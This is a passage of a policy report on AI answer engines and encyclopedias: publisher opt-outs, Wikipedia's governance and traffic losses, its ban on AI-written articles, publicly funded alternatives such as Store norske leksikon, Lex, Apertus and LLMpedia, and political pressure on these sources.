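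Even a lawful coalition has bargaining power only if the AI company needs its members' work. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An answer engine also has free substitutes for many articles. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse its text, so the Wikimedia Foundation can charge AI companies for more convenient access but can't withhold the articles. Coalitions would probably have the most bargaining power when they supply recent news, local reporting or specialist research, which are harder to replace.

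### What readers stand to gain or lose

The CMA's draft guidance would have required Google to publish measurements of how factual its AI answers were. Google objected that this would help rivals and people trying to manipulate its systems. The CMA dropped the proposal, partly because only Google would have had to publish such figures and partly because the CMA had no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google now has to explain only how it ensures and measures factuality.

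This reasoning makes sense for a competition regulator, but it doesn't help a reader who gets a wrong answer. If every answer engine made the same number of mistakes, none would have an unfair advantage, but the public would still be misinformed.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for publishers whose text Google credits wrongly, because Google's index covers several billion websites. Publishers can use Google's existing feedback buttons or withdraw the affected pages. Withdrawing pages may protect a newspaper's reputation, but it won't correct what readers have already seen.

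Opt-outs could also make answers worse. Rand (2026), in *Google lets us opt out of Ai Search. But why would we?*, points out that a news publisher may not want Google to give away its journalism, while a manufacturer usually wants to appear in AI answers. Suppose someone asks whether heat pumps work in old houses. A magazine that spent a winter testing them has a reason to opt out, but the companies that sell them don't. If the magazine opts out, the answer will rely more on the sellers.

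The CMA doesn't expect publishers' withdrawals from AI training to reduce the quality of answers much, because Google already has a huge index and can pay for the text it needs. That is plausible for settled subjects, but less so for a new drug or a recent election, where older text is little help. So few publishers have tried the opt-out that its effect can hardly be measured yet. When a large publisher opts out, researchers could compare answers to the same questions before and after.

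Forcing publishers to stay could be worse in the long run. If AI answers take away the income that pays for careful testing, the magazine may stop testing, and nobody will have the results. The CMA's case for the rule rests largely on this risk. An opt-out would keep the magazine in business and its findings in AI answers if it led to payment, but the answers would lose those findings if the magazine only withdrew.

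Helping rivals enter the market has limits too. A reader who distrusts one assistant could choose from a dozen others, but they might all retrieve pages from Google's or Microsoft's index and take their facts from the same Wikipedia article. An error in that article could then appear in every answer. Buying results from Google, as the American judgment allows, would help a new company get started, but the company would also be relying on Google's choice of sources.

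Paid licences could instead divide the sources among AI companies. If a medical publisher sold its text to only one AI company, people using other answer engines would get poorer answers, and small companies might not be able to afford such deals. Competition authorities could forbid a dominant company from buying such exclusive rights. The American judge has already barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, but that ban doesn't cover exclusive rights to the text used for answers.

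## Can volunteer-run encyclopedias remain an independent check?

Because Wikipedia has no owner, its articles can serve as a check on AI-written text about the same subjects. To remain one, it needs to keep enough volunteers and readers and avoid relying too heavily on AI companies' money.

### Who decides what

Wikipedia's editors make most decisions article by article. Anyone can edit most articles, and an edit stands until somebody objects. The editors involved then argue on the talk page until they reach what Wikipedia calls consensus, which isn't the same as a majority. Whoever closes a formal discussion is supposed to judge the arguments by the site's policies, and can discount votes given without a reason.

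English Wikipedia has roughly 800 administrators, volunteers whom other editors have trusted with tools to delete or lock pages and block accounts. They get no extra say over what an article states, and they aren't supposed to use their tools in a dispute they have joined. Since late 2024, a petition signed by 25 editors has been enough to make an administrator seek approval again or step down.

The Arbitration Committee, fifteen volunteers elected by the editors, handles the most serious disputes. It rules on editors' behaviour but not on article content. In January 2025 it barred several editors on both sides of the dispute over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from articles on the subject, without ruling on what those articles should contain.

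Editors also discuss and rate how reliable sources are, and in 2017 they decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* in most cases. One rating can affect thousands of articles, so the list of ratings is probably the closest thing Wikipedia has to an AI model's standing instructions. But the list is public, and any editor can ask to reopen a rating.

The Wikimedia Foundation owns Wikipedia's servers and name, employs its engineers and can ban users. Volunteers write the articles, and they have defied the Foundation more than once. In 2019 the Foundation banned an administrator called Fram for a year without publishing its evidence. More than 20 administrators resigned in protest, and the Arbitration Committee later reviewed the case and lifted the ban, though Fram lost his administrator's tools. In June 2025 the Foundation dropped a planned test of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles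 within days because editors were furious.

Even Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, can't overrule its editors. In November 2025 he argued on a talk page that the article "Gaza genocide" shouldn't state in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, but many editors disagreed. By contrast, when Musk disliked Grok's answer about the biggest threat to civilisation, the answer was different the next day.

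### A dispute over the word "recession"

In July 2022 the American economy was about to record a second consecutive quarter of falling output. Newspapers and many economists use two such quarters as a rule of thumb for a recession. In the United States, though, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research usually decides, and it also looks at jobs, incomes and other data. The White House had just pointed this out, so Wikipedia's definition of "recession" became important to both political parties.

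Editors began changing the definition in the article "Recession", and others undid their changes. To limit such fights, Wikipedia forbids anyone to undo other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. An administrator then stopped new and unregistered users from editing the page for several days, which moved the argument to the talk page. There, editors had to show which published sources supported each definition, and both definitions had good ones.

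The article's opening eventually said that definitions vary between countries and scholars. It gave two quarters of decline as a common practical definition and also described the American committee's broader one.

If the editors hadn't settled it, any of them could have opened a request for comment, which invites people from across the site to give their views, usually for 30 days. An experienced editor who hadn't taken part would then have judged the result. The arbitrators would have stepped in only if somebody had kept breaking the rules.

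Musk complained during the row that Wikipedia was losing its objectivity. Anyone can still judge that complaint by reading every version of the definition and the arguments about it. But arguing over edits is tiring, and a newcomer with a good source and one free evening could easily lose to somebody who comes back every day.

### Leaving with the text

If the volunteers lose control of Wikipedia, its licence lets them copy all of it and carry on elsewhere. In February 2002 many contributors to the Spanish edition did this because they feared that Wikipedia would start running advertisements. They moved to a server at the University of Seville and called their copy Enciclopedia Libre. For a while it was larger than the Spanish Wikipedia. Wikipedia has never carried advertisements. The Spanish departure may not be the main reason, but it showed the management that the volunteers could leave.

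It would be much harder for volunteers to leave and start a copy today, because they could take the articles but not the name, the readers, the place in Google's results or most of the other volunteers. The licence also lets people who want more central control reuse the articles, as Grokipedia and the Russian and Chinese copies show. It therefore protects the text well but gives much less protection to the community that keeps the text up to date.

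A newer question is whether AI companies have to obey the licence at all. On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation submitted a brief in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The two companies say that copying web pages to train their models is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The Foundation agrees about training, but argues that a chatbot that fetches a page to answer somebody's question must follow the page's licence (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). For a Wikipedia article, that would mean giving credit. In early November the judge hadn't yet decided whether to accept the brief.

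A rule like this would send some readers back to a page where they could see the history and fix mistakes, but it would leave large gaps. Copyright protects wording, not facts, so a chatbot that fully restated an article in its own words might not have to credit it. The Foundation's position also gives up any claim to credit when articles are used to train models.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

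For about a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. Its articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany, and described the Jasenovac concentration camp in euphemisms. The group blocked editors who objected. Blocked editors couldn't vote, so the group tended to win later administrator elections.

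Croatian newspapers covered the capture in 2013, and the education minister told pupils to use other sources. But each language edition of Wikipedia customarily governs itself, and outsiders were reluctant to step in. It took until November 2020 for volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects to ban the group's most prominent administrator from all of them. In 2021, a report commissioned by the Foundation confirmed the capture and attributed it partly to the division of closely related languages into separate Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which had left each with a smaller and more uniform community.

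The Croatian Wikipedia case is strong evidence that openness is not enough. A public record only helps if somebody has both the power and the will to act on it. DiResta and Robertson needed about three months to notice and prove that Grokipedia had stopped updating. People could see what was wrong with Croatian Wikipedia from the start, but it still took seven years after the newspaper stories to remove the person most responsible.

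Small editions can also go wrong through neglect. In 2020 a Reddit user found that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with odd spellings. He seems to have meant well, and for years nobody who knew Scots was checking his work.

Research on other volunteer projects suggests that capture is a common danger. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis in 2014 and found that, as they grew, their early leaders tended to entrench themselves and reject more of the newcomers' work. English Wikipedia has so many editors that one group would struggle to take over the whole site, but a few determined people could dominate an obscure subject.

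### Charges of political bias

Besides the Manhattan Institute's finding about tone towards politicians, the best-known evidence of a left-wing slant comes from the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu. In 2012 they examined about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics, counting phrases that one party in Congress uses more often than the other. Early Wikipedia leaned towards the Democrats. The average later moved closer to the centre, mainly because newer articles leaned towards the Republicans, while the older ones changed little.

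Greenstein and Zhu then compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles in Wikipedia and *Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the gap was smaller in articles with many revisions, so the volunteer process seems to correct slant where enough people take part. A weakness of their method is that an article can use a party's favourite phrase because it is describing that party's policy.

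A 2019 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* estimated editors' politics from the pages they worked on and found that politically mixed groups produced better articles than one-sided or moderate groups. This supports the conservative critics in one respect, because if conservatives leave or feel unwelcome, the articles lose some of the disagreement that improves them.

Larry Sanger, the co-founder turned critic, published nine theses for reform in autumn 2025. He wants Wikipedia to:

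- stop describing its decisions as consensus
- allow competing articles on the same subject
- abolish source blacklists
- return to its original neutrality policy
- repeal the rule "Ignore all rules"
- reveal who its most powerful editors are
- let the public rate articles
- end most indefinite blocks
- set up an elected legislature to make policy

Some of these would make it easier to see who holds power. Sanger points out that most editors with the highest permissions are anonymous, so readers can't check them for conflicts of interest. The usual reply is that named editors would be easier to threaten. This is plausible, because in January 2025 *The Forward* published documents in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and target Wikipedia editors whom it accused of antisemitism. Wikipedia could instead require its arbitrators to declare conflicts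 of interest in confidence.

Wikipedia has tried something similar to public ratings. It ran a feedback tool for several years and removed it in 2014, after editors found that sorting out the useful comments took too much work. Software could now do much of that sorting, so the idea may deserve another trial.

Abolishing source blacklists is riskier. Without them, an encyclopedia could end up relying on outlets like InfoWars, which Grokipedia has cited in support of a conspiracy theory. Sanger may be right that editors have misjudged particular outlets, but that is a reason to review those ratings. Competing articles would give minority views more room, but, as Harris warns, readers might choose between them out of party loyalty.

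### A smaller group does the governing

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) measured how many people took part in running English Wikipedia over almost 25 years. They sorted edits by kind of page: articles, talk pages, messages between editors, governance pages (where editors set policy and hold formal discussions), and the talk pages attached to those governance pages. They left out people without accounts and the bots they could identify.

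Editing peaked around 2007 and has since fallen on all five kinds of page, most steeply on the pages for discussing governance. About 7% of active editors used those discussion pages in a given month at the peak, but only 0.8% did by June 2025. The share using the governance pages themselves fell from 9.7% to 3.5%. The share using article talk pages held up much better, at 9.2%.

The most active 1% of editors now make a larger share of the edits on every kind of page except governance pages. Editors have also become more specialised, and switch between kinds of page less often during a session. Reeves and colleagues worry that losing a few editors could therefore disrupt a lot of work. These changes also increase the advantage that people with time to spare have always had on Wikipedia.

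The same study tested whether OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made things worse. Relative to article edits, edits to governance pages were 22% lower after the release and edits to the discussions about them were 25% lower, but the month-to-month rate of change was no different. The study also found no lasting change in the trends for the number of edits or editors on any of the coordination pages.

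The sudden drop is hard to explain, because few people would have stopped discussing Wikipedia's policies over a chatbot that had just come out. The statistical model, as published, gives all five kinds of page the same underlying trend, so some of the older decline in governance work could show up as a drop after ChatGPT. The study also uses article edits as its baseline, so its finding about long-term trends would not reflect any damage that ChatGPT did equally to articles and to the pages around them.

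### Losing readers to AI answers

Wikipedia recruits its editors and donors from among its readers, so it needs visitors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Pew Research Center notes that the Foundation blamed generative AI and search summaries, but comparing two years can't separate their effects from those of other causes, such as young people looking things up on video apps.

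Counting human readers has also become difficult. Bots and other programs made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, and some of them pose as people. The Foundation noticed the 8% fall only after it improved its filters, because it had first mistaken a wave of bot visits for human ones. Volunteers then found unexplained jumps in the counts for many editions in the Latin alphabet, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*. In early 2026, people from the Afrikaans edition were still asking for help with its figures. Page-view totals from November 2025 on may therefore hide a further fall.

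*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect of Google's AI Overviews. Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, well before they reached Germany or France. The researchers counted monthly visits from search engines to each of about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 that exist in both English and French, over 13 months starting in December 2023.

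They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose search visits to English articles fell from 100 to 90 after May, while visits to the German versions fell from 100 to 95. Something other than Overviews presumably caused the German fall and would have reduced English visits to 95 too. The effect of Overviews is the remaining drop from 95 to 90, or about 5%.

The real calculation does this for all the articles together, with the formula

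expected visits = exp(*a* + *m* + *β*)

where *a* stands for an article's usual popularity in that language and *m* for whatever affected both languages that month. The last term, *β*, counts only for English articles from May 2024 onwards. Compared with German, *β* was −0.0561, and since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455, English search visits were 5.45% lower than they would otherwise have been. Compared with French, they were 4.82% lower. The average of the two comes to about 100 million lost visits a month.

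These results assume that English and German search visits would have moved in step without Overviews. A test that treated March 2024 as the arrival date of Overviews showed no significant effect, which gives the assumption some support. But the true effect could be zero if unrelated changes after May were more than about 40% as large as the biggest change before May (35% for French).

The estimate also depends on how the comparison is made. An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. It used total page views instead of search visits, compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and measured changes in the number of views instead of percentage changes. English articles had nearly ten times as many views as the others, so the same seasonal percentage drop in every language would have looked like a large loss for English. On average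 in that version, English views fell by about 17% and views in the other four languages fell by about 14%, a difference of about 3 percentage points.

The latest version corrects for this but still finds a 16.5% loss when it uses Japanese Wikipedia for comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. About 5% is the most defensible figure for 2024. Google has since brought Overviews to many more countries, so the loss today may well be larger.

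Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google had already objected more broadly in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, writing that total clicks from search to websites had stayed "relatively stable" from one year to the next and that outside reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods. Even if total clicks were stable, Wikipedia could have lost visits while other sites gained them. Google could settle the matter by publishing how often people click through to Wikipedia with and without an Overview on the page.

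A loss of around 5% looks plausible given experimental evidence on clicks. PPC Land reports that clicks on ordinary results fell 39.8% when an Overview appeared. That figure applies only to searches with an Overview, while the Wikipedia estimate covers all search visits from every country. If half of English Wikipedia's search visitors were American and a fifth of their searches showed an Overview, a 40% fall in clicks from those searches would reduce total search visits by 4%.

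Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors. When China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors outside the mainland could still edit, but they cut their contributions by about 43% on average, apparently because they had lost much of their audience. A 5% loss of readers is tiny by comparison, but the danger is that it continues year after year, since each lost reader is one fewer person who might spot an error.

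### The ban on AI-written text

In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing, provided they check each one and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

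News reports give the vote as either 40 to 2 or 44 to 2, possibly because people counted at different times or classified comments that weren't plain votes differently. The gap doesn't affect the outcome, because consensus on Wikipedia doesn't depend on the exact count and support was overwhelming either way. Fewer than 50 people settled a rule for about 7 million articles, though any of the edition's roughly 270,000 active editors could have taken part.

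Supporters of the ban have a strong practical argument. A volunteer may need an afternoon to check an article that a model can write in a minute. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, examined 178 student articles that a detection program had flagged as AI-written. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds contained statements that the cited source, though real, didn't support. An editor can find mistakes like these only by reading the source.

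Wales agrees with the strict approach. He told the news agency AFP in June that newer models make things up less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

The case for a looser rule is that whether a sentence is well sourced doesn't depend on who wrote it. Models have improved quickly, and as Adair found with Grokipedia, they can find useful details that volunteers miss. Editors also can't reliably identify AI text, so a ban may penalize honest people who write blandly and miss careful rule-breakers. Wikipedia has fewer volunteers each year and may eventually have to accept the help. It could start by letting experienced editors use AI drafts if they disclose this publicly and vouch for every citation.

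That would be worth a small trial, but independence matters as well as accuracy. If most of Wikipedia's text came from the same few companies' models, it would tend to share their errors and gaps, and comparing it with an AI answer would reveal much less. That is a good reason for people to keep writing most of a work meant to be a check on those models, even if the models become more accurate than the volunteers.

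### Money from AI companies

Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation launched in 2021, sells companies a faster and better organised feed of Wikipedia's free text, with guaranteed service. Google became its first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. OpenAI and Musk's company weren't on the list. The Foundation doesn't publish what each customer pays.

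Wikimedia Enterprise brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, up from roughly $3.4 million the year before. That was about 4% of the Foundation's income, most of which comes from millions of small donations. At that level, no single customer could do the Foundation much financial harm by leaving, and the Foundation has said it doesn't expect Enterprise to supply more than 30% of its income.

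Companies have good reason to pay for Wikipedia text they could copy for free, because programs that collect it page by page are slow and can break when the site changes. These programs also raise the Wikimedia Foundation's costs. People mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers store, but crawlers request obscure pages that the main data centres have to supply. As a result, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to a presentation by the Foundation. Charging heavy users for a separate feed recovers some of that cost.

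Enterprise customers have no formal say over articles, and the volunteers who write them receive none of the money. A company that wanted to influence an article would gain more from hiring someone to edit it, which Wikipedia allows if the editor discloses who is paying. The Foundation is more exposed to pressure. If it came to rely on Google for a fifth of its budget, it might hesitate to complain to a regulator about AI Overviews or to file another brief like the one in October.

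The Wikimedia Foundation currently depends on Google much more for readers than for money. If losing readers reduced its income from sources other than Wikimedia Enterprise by 10%, it would lose about $20 million a year, more than twice what Enterprise earned from all its customers in the year to June 2025.

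## Can public funding provide an alternative without giving governments control?

Norway and Denmark have free online encyclopedias that experts write and taxpayers largely pay for. Switzerland has used public money to build an open language model, and two researchers in Dresden have built an AI-written encyclopedia whose prompts and articles anyone can inspect. So far the Nordic encyclopedias have had more trouble with grants running out than with ministers interfering. Russia and China are examples of government interference, and a government can shape an encyclopedia without owning or funding it.

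### Norway's university encyclopedia

In 2010 a commercial publisher gave up running Store norske leksikon (SNL), Norway's main general encyclopedia. *How to Build an Encyclopedia for the 21st Century* (Bolstad and Pettersen, 2019) attributes the decision to the move online, which had made the encyclopedia unprofitable. Two charitable foundations kept it going until the country's universities formed an association to own it. The association also won state support from a newly elected right-of-centre government, as SNL reported at the time. The University of Bergen's page *Store norske leksikon* lists all of Norway's universities as members, along with the two foundations and the national academy of science.

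The members elect the board. In 2022 the head of one of the foundations chaired it, five of the other seven board members worked at universities, and no ministry had a seat. SNL also follows a Norwegian code that gives a publication's editor, not its owners, the final say over content.

The association had an income of 29.1 million kroner in 2021, or about $3.4 million. Members' fees made up 56% of this and a direct state grant 20%. The state's total share is larger because it also funds most of the universities that pay the fees, but that money passes through many separate institutions. A minister who disliked an article could cut the direct grant fairly easily but would struggle to make every university withdraw.

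In 2022 SNL had 22 employees, equivalent to about 15 full-time staff, and 1,125 subject editors, most of them researchers. It averaged 3 million users a month in a country of about 5.5 million people, though this probably counts some people more than once because they use several devices. Each article read cost about 0.27 kroner, or three US cents.

As on Grokipedia, anyone can propose a change to SNL, but an expert checks it before it goes live. Kjøll and Godal explain in *Store Norske Leksikon* that contributors must use their full names. The site shows every revision, who proposed it and who approved it. SNL tries to report what researchers agree on and summarise their disagreements, rather than treating neutrality as a goal in itself. This gives academics a lot of power, so someone who thinks Wikipedia trusts universities too much would have the same complaint about SNL.

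Foreign governments can be a threat too. Erik Bolstad, SNL's chief editor, said in 2022 that the site was attacked almost every week, he was fairly sure by Russian networks of hijacked computers. The year before, someone had opened 6,500 accounts from Russia in one night. He most feared that a hacker would take over the account of the expert on Ukraine's history and rewrite the articles unnoticed. The public log would record the changes under the expert's name.

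SNL faces the same competition from AI as Wikipedia. Hoff (2026) reports in *Raser over KI-skraping* that AI is causing the biggest change in how people read SNL since it went online in 2000.

### Grants that run out

SNL opened a children's edition, Lille norske leksikon, in autumn 2024. Professional children's writers and journalists simplify SNL's articles for eleven-year-olds, and SNL's experts check the results. Foundations helped pay the start-up costs. Readers have opened its articles more than 8 million times, but it will close unless it gets 7 million kroner a year in public money from 2027, a little over one krone per Norwegian. By 3 November 2026, about 21,000 pupils, teachers and parents had signed statements of support, according to ABC Nyheter's *21 000 støtteerklæringer til Lille norske leksikon som trues av nedleggelse* (2026). The campaign's own count later passed 37,000.

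Denmark's encyclopedia, Lex, went through a similar crisis earlier. It is run by Foreningen lex.dk, an association whose four members are the publisher Gyldendal, a foundation, the country's universities and a society for Danish language and literature. *ITU-professor bidrager til nyt dansk online-leksikon med troværdig information* (Kickbusch, 2020) reports that Lex opened in May 2020 with more than 200,000 free articles, months early because the pandemic had closed schools. According to the association, the state had granted 23 million Danish kroner for 2019 to 2022.

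Before that grant ended, the government proposed a budget with no new money for Lex. *ITU-Professor om lukningstruet database* (Jensen, 2021) describes a site with over a million users that faced closure. Foreningen lex.dk said it needed about 19 million kroner a year and had 5.1 million for 2022. Private foundations offered about 11 million, but only for new projects and only if the state also took part. Lex survived and now has more than 600 researchers and nearly 2 million visits a month.

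The free Danish Dictionary has had the same problem. Its publisher asked for 6.4 million kroner for 2026 and warned that work would have to stop without the funding, but the state budget included nothing for the dictionary, according to doi.dk's *Nødlidende onlineordbog blev ikke reddet af finanslov som håbet*.

None of these disputes seems to have been about an article's content. Still, editors who must ask politicians for rescue funding every few years have a reason not to annoy them. Researchers could use the public edit histories to check whether articles about the governing parties become less critical in the months before a budget.

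### A public language model

In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Anyone can download the model, run it and change it. The developers also published their training methods and the software for rebuilding the training data, which commercial companies rarely do. Training the larger of the first two versions took about six million hours on specialised chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $12 million. Nobody can count Apertus's users exactly, because people run copies on their own computers.

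A future Swiss government could stop paying for new versions of Apertus, but it couldn't take back or secretly alter the copies people already have. Apertus is therefore better protected from its funder than a model that exists only on its owner's servers.

To serve as a reference work, Apertus would need retrieval from good sources and either standing articles or a public record of its answers. Someone would have to handle corrections, publish its instructions and log every change to them. Each answer would also cost money to generate. Research grants usually pay to build something new, but an answer engine has to keep running after the researchers have moved on.

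Training text is another difficulty. Apertus's developers left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even those that did so after their text was collected. This respects publishers' wishes, but the model loses some good journalism. Norway may pay for such text instead. Kopinor's *Trening av norske sprakmodeller* (2026) describes broad political agreement on building models on Norwegian and Sami language, history and culture, while protecting authors' financial interests. Kopinor collects licence fees for authors and publishers, so it would gain from such payments. But a project led by Norway's National Library found that training on copyrighted newspapers and books improved its models, although fiction may have made them slightly worse.

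Lex has set out on a cheaper project with Aarhus University to build a chatbot that answers from the encyclopedia's own articles and shows its sources. Readers who doubted an answer could open the article and see who wrote and approved it. The two organisations would still have to test how often the chatbot misstates the articles.

### LLMpedia, an AI-written encyclopedia with an open process

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles, written by gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for roughly $3,500. Starting from a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, the model proposed six or seven section headings, wrote the article and marked other subjects worth linking to. Software merged different spellings of the same name, the model removed links too general for an article, such as "engineer", and a further check removed duplicates.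 The remaining subjects joined a queue, and the model wrote about each in turn.

The model wrote every article without retrieving outside information, so any mistakes must have come from the model itself, whereas outsiders struggle to trace Grokipedia's mistakes to a cause. Without retrieval, however, LLMpedia can't cover events after the model's training. It also repeats a familiar error by treating two subjects with exactly the same name as one, so it could have had only one article for both Bill Adairs.

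Saeed and Razniewski compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on the subjects of 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles that also existed on Grokipedia. A second OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, picked up to ten factual claims from each encyclopedia's article, then checked them against the Wikipedia article and marked each as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle. On average, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims and contradicted only 0.8%. For Grokipedia, it supported 79.1% and contradicted only 1.8%.

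Saeed and Razniewski call the first pair of figures "true rates", but a correct fact that Wikipedia leaves out lowers the score as much as a false one. Unsettled claims account for most of the gap between the two encyclopedias. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words against LLMpedia's 2,016, and they may well contain more true details that Wikipedia lacks, of the kind Adair praised. When the judge checked claims against other vetted websites instead of Wikipedia, LLMpedia's lead shrank to 2.9 percentage points (76.3% against 73.4%).

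The judge also makes mistakes. A person checked 99 of its verdicts from the Wikipedia test, including 33 where it had found a contradiction, and counted only 24 contradictions. The difference between 0.8% and 1.8% is therefore hard to rely on. LLMpedia does better on famous subjects than on its collection as a whole. In a random sample from the whole collection, Wikipedia had an article on only 57% of the subjects and supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects.

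The test suggests that two academics with a few thousand dollars can produce articles on well-known subjects that are nearly as accurate as Grokipedia's, and perhaps more accurate. It did not measure balance or whether the articles left out important facts.

In another experiment, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author or a conservative one. On Dutch colonialism in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while the conservative versions included more about development. Of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, the share it supported hardly changed. An owner could therefore slant an encyclopedia with one instruction, and it could still do well on an accuracy test.

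Anyone can read that instruction in LLMpedia, because its prompts, articles and verdicts are public. But OpenAI keeps gpt-5-mini's training secret. Running the same process on Apertus would make the training stage public too, though the articles would probably be somewhat less accurate. On subjects that all the tested models covered, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia was about ten percentage points lower for Llama, an open model about the size of the larger Apertus, than for gpt-5-mini.

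| | Who runs it | Money | People | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store norske leksikon | Association of universities, foundations and the science academy | NOK 29.1 million income in 2021 | 22 employees and 1,125 subject editors in 2022 | 3 million users a month in 2022 |
| Lex | Association of universities, a publisher, a foundation and a language society | DKK 23 million from the state for 2019–22 | More than 600 researchers | Nearly 2 million visits a month |
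| Apertus | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Public research funding | University researchers and engineers | Free to download, so hard to count |
| LLMpedia | Two researchers in Dresden | About $3,500 to generate the articles | The same two researchers | Mainly research |

### Encyclopedias that governments shape

Vladimir Medeyko, who founded Ruwiki, had previously led the association of Wikipedia's supporters in Russia. Mykola Trokhymovych and colleagues compared more than 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with Ruwiki's copies and found the great majority unchanged. Ruwiki's editors had mostly changed politically sensitive topics, such as the war in Ukraine and the status of the territory Russia occupies. Someone who opened a few articles at random could easily conclude that the two encyclopedias were the same.

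Russia has also put pressure on Wikipedia itself. Its courts have repeatedly fined the Wikimedia Foundation for refusing to delete material about the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 the Russian association that supported Wikipedia closed after its director lost his job at Moscow State University and learned that the authorities were about to label him a foreign agent.

China's largest encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, belongs to the private search company Baidu. Volunteers write its more than 25 million articles, and Baidu checks edits before publishing them. Chinese law makes the company responsible for banned material, so it has good reason to remove more than officials ask for. Its article on Tiananmen Square leaves out the army's killing of protesters in 1989. When the researcher Jason Q. Ng compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia in 2013, he found it difficult to tell whether users,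 the company or the government had caused a particular omission. Since August 2023, China has also required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values".

The Chinese government didn't need to give Baidu a grant to get this result. It has blocked every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019, and it can punish Baidu, so Baidu Baike would not have been independent even if it had turned down public money.

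### Pressure from officials in democracies

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's stated reason is that ideological aims, especially diversity, equity and inclusion, can make answers less accurate. One example it gives is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures.

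The order covers only what the government buys, and it says officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold to everyone else. It also lets companies comply by disclosing their instructions and test results, which is much of what critics want from Grokipedia. But it singles out one side's ideology as the main danger. A company with large federal contracts might also find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies officials than to maintain two, and the public would then get a model shaped by the government's preferences.

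The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey argued that presenting such answers as fact might deceive consumers. Consumer law rightly applies when a company lies about its product, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and this inquiry came close to threatening companies over a political view.

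Officials have investigated Wikipedia for several reasons:

- In November 2024 India's information ministry cited complaints of bias and control by a small group of editors. It asked why it shouldn't treat Wikipedia as a publisher, which could make the site liable for its articles.
- In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the acting federal prosecutor for Washington, DC, accused the Wikimedia Foundation of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, and questioned its tax exemption.
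- In August 2025 two Republican committee leaders in the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised efforts to insert bias, particularly against Israel. They asked for details that could identify editors whom Wikipedia's arbitrators had disciplined.
- In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz complained of left-wing bias and pointed to the editors' ratings of news outlets.

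Some of these concerns are reasonable, since groups do try to slant Wikipedia and its arbitrators have banned editors for it. But demanding editors' identities is a poor way to investigate bias, because anyone can read what the editors wrote. Volunteers who fear exposure may stop working on the subjects that most need careful editing.

A law can also threaten an encyclopedia by accident. Britain's Online Safety Act puts its strictest duties on very large websites, and the Wikimedia Foundation feared these would force it to verify editors' identities. In August 2025 the High Court dismissed the foundation's challenge, but warned the government and the regulator that they were not free to seriously impede Wikipedia's work.

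### What American free-speech law allows

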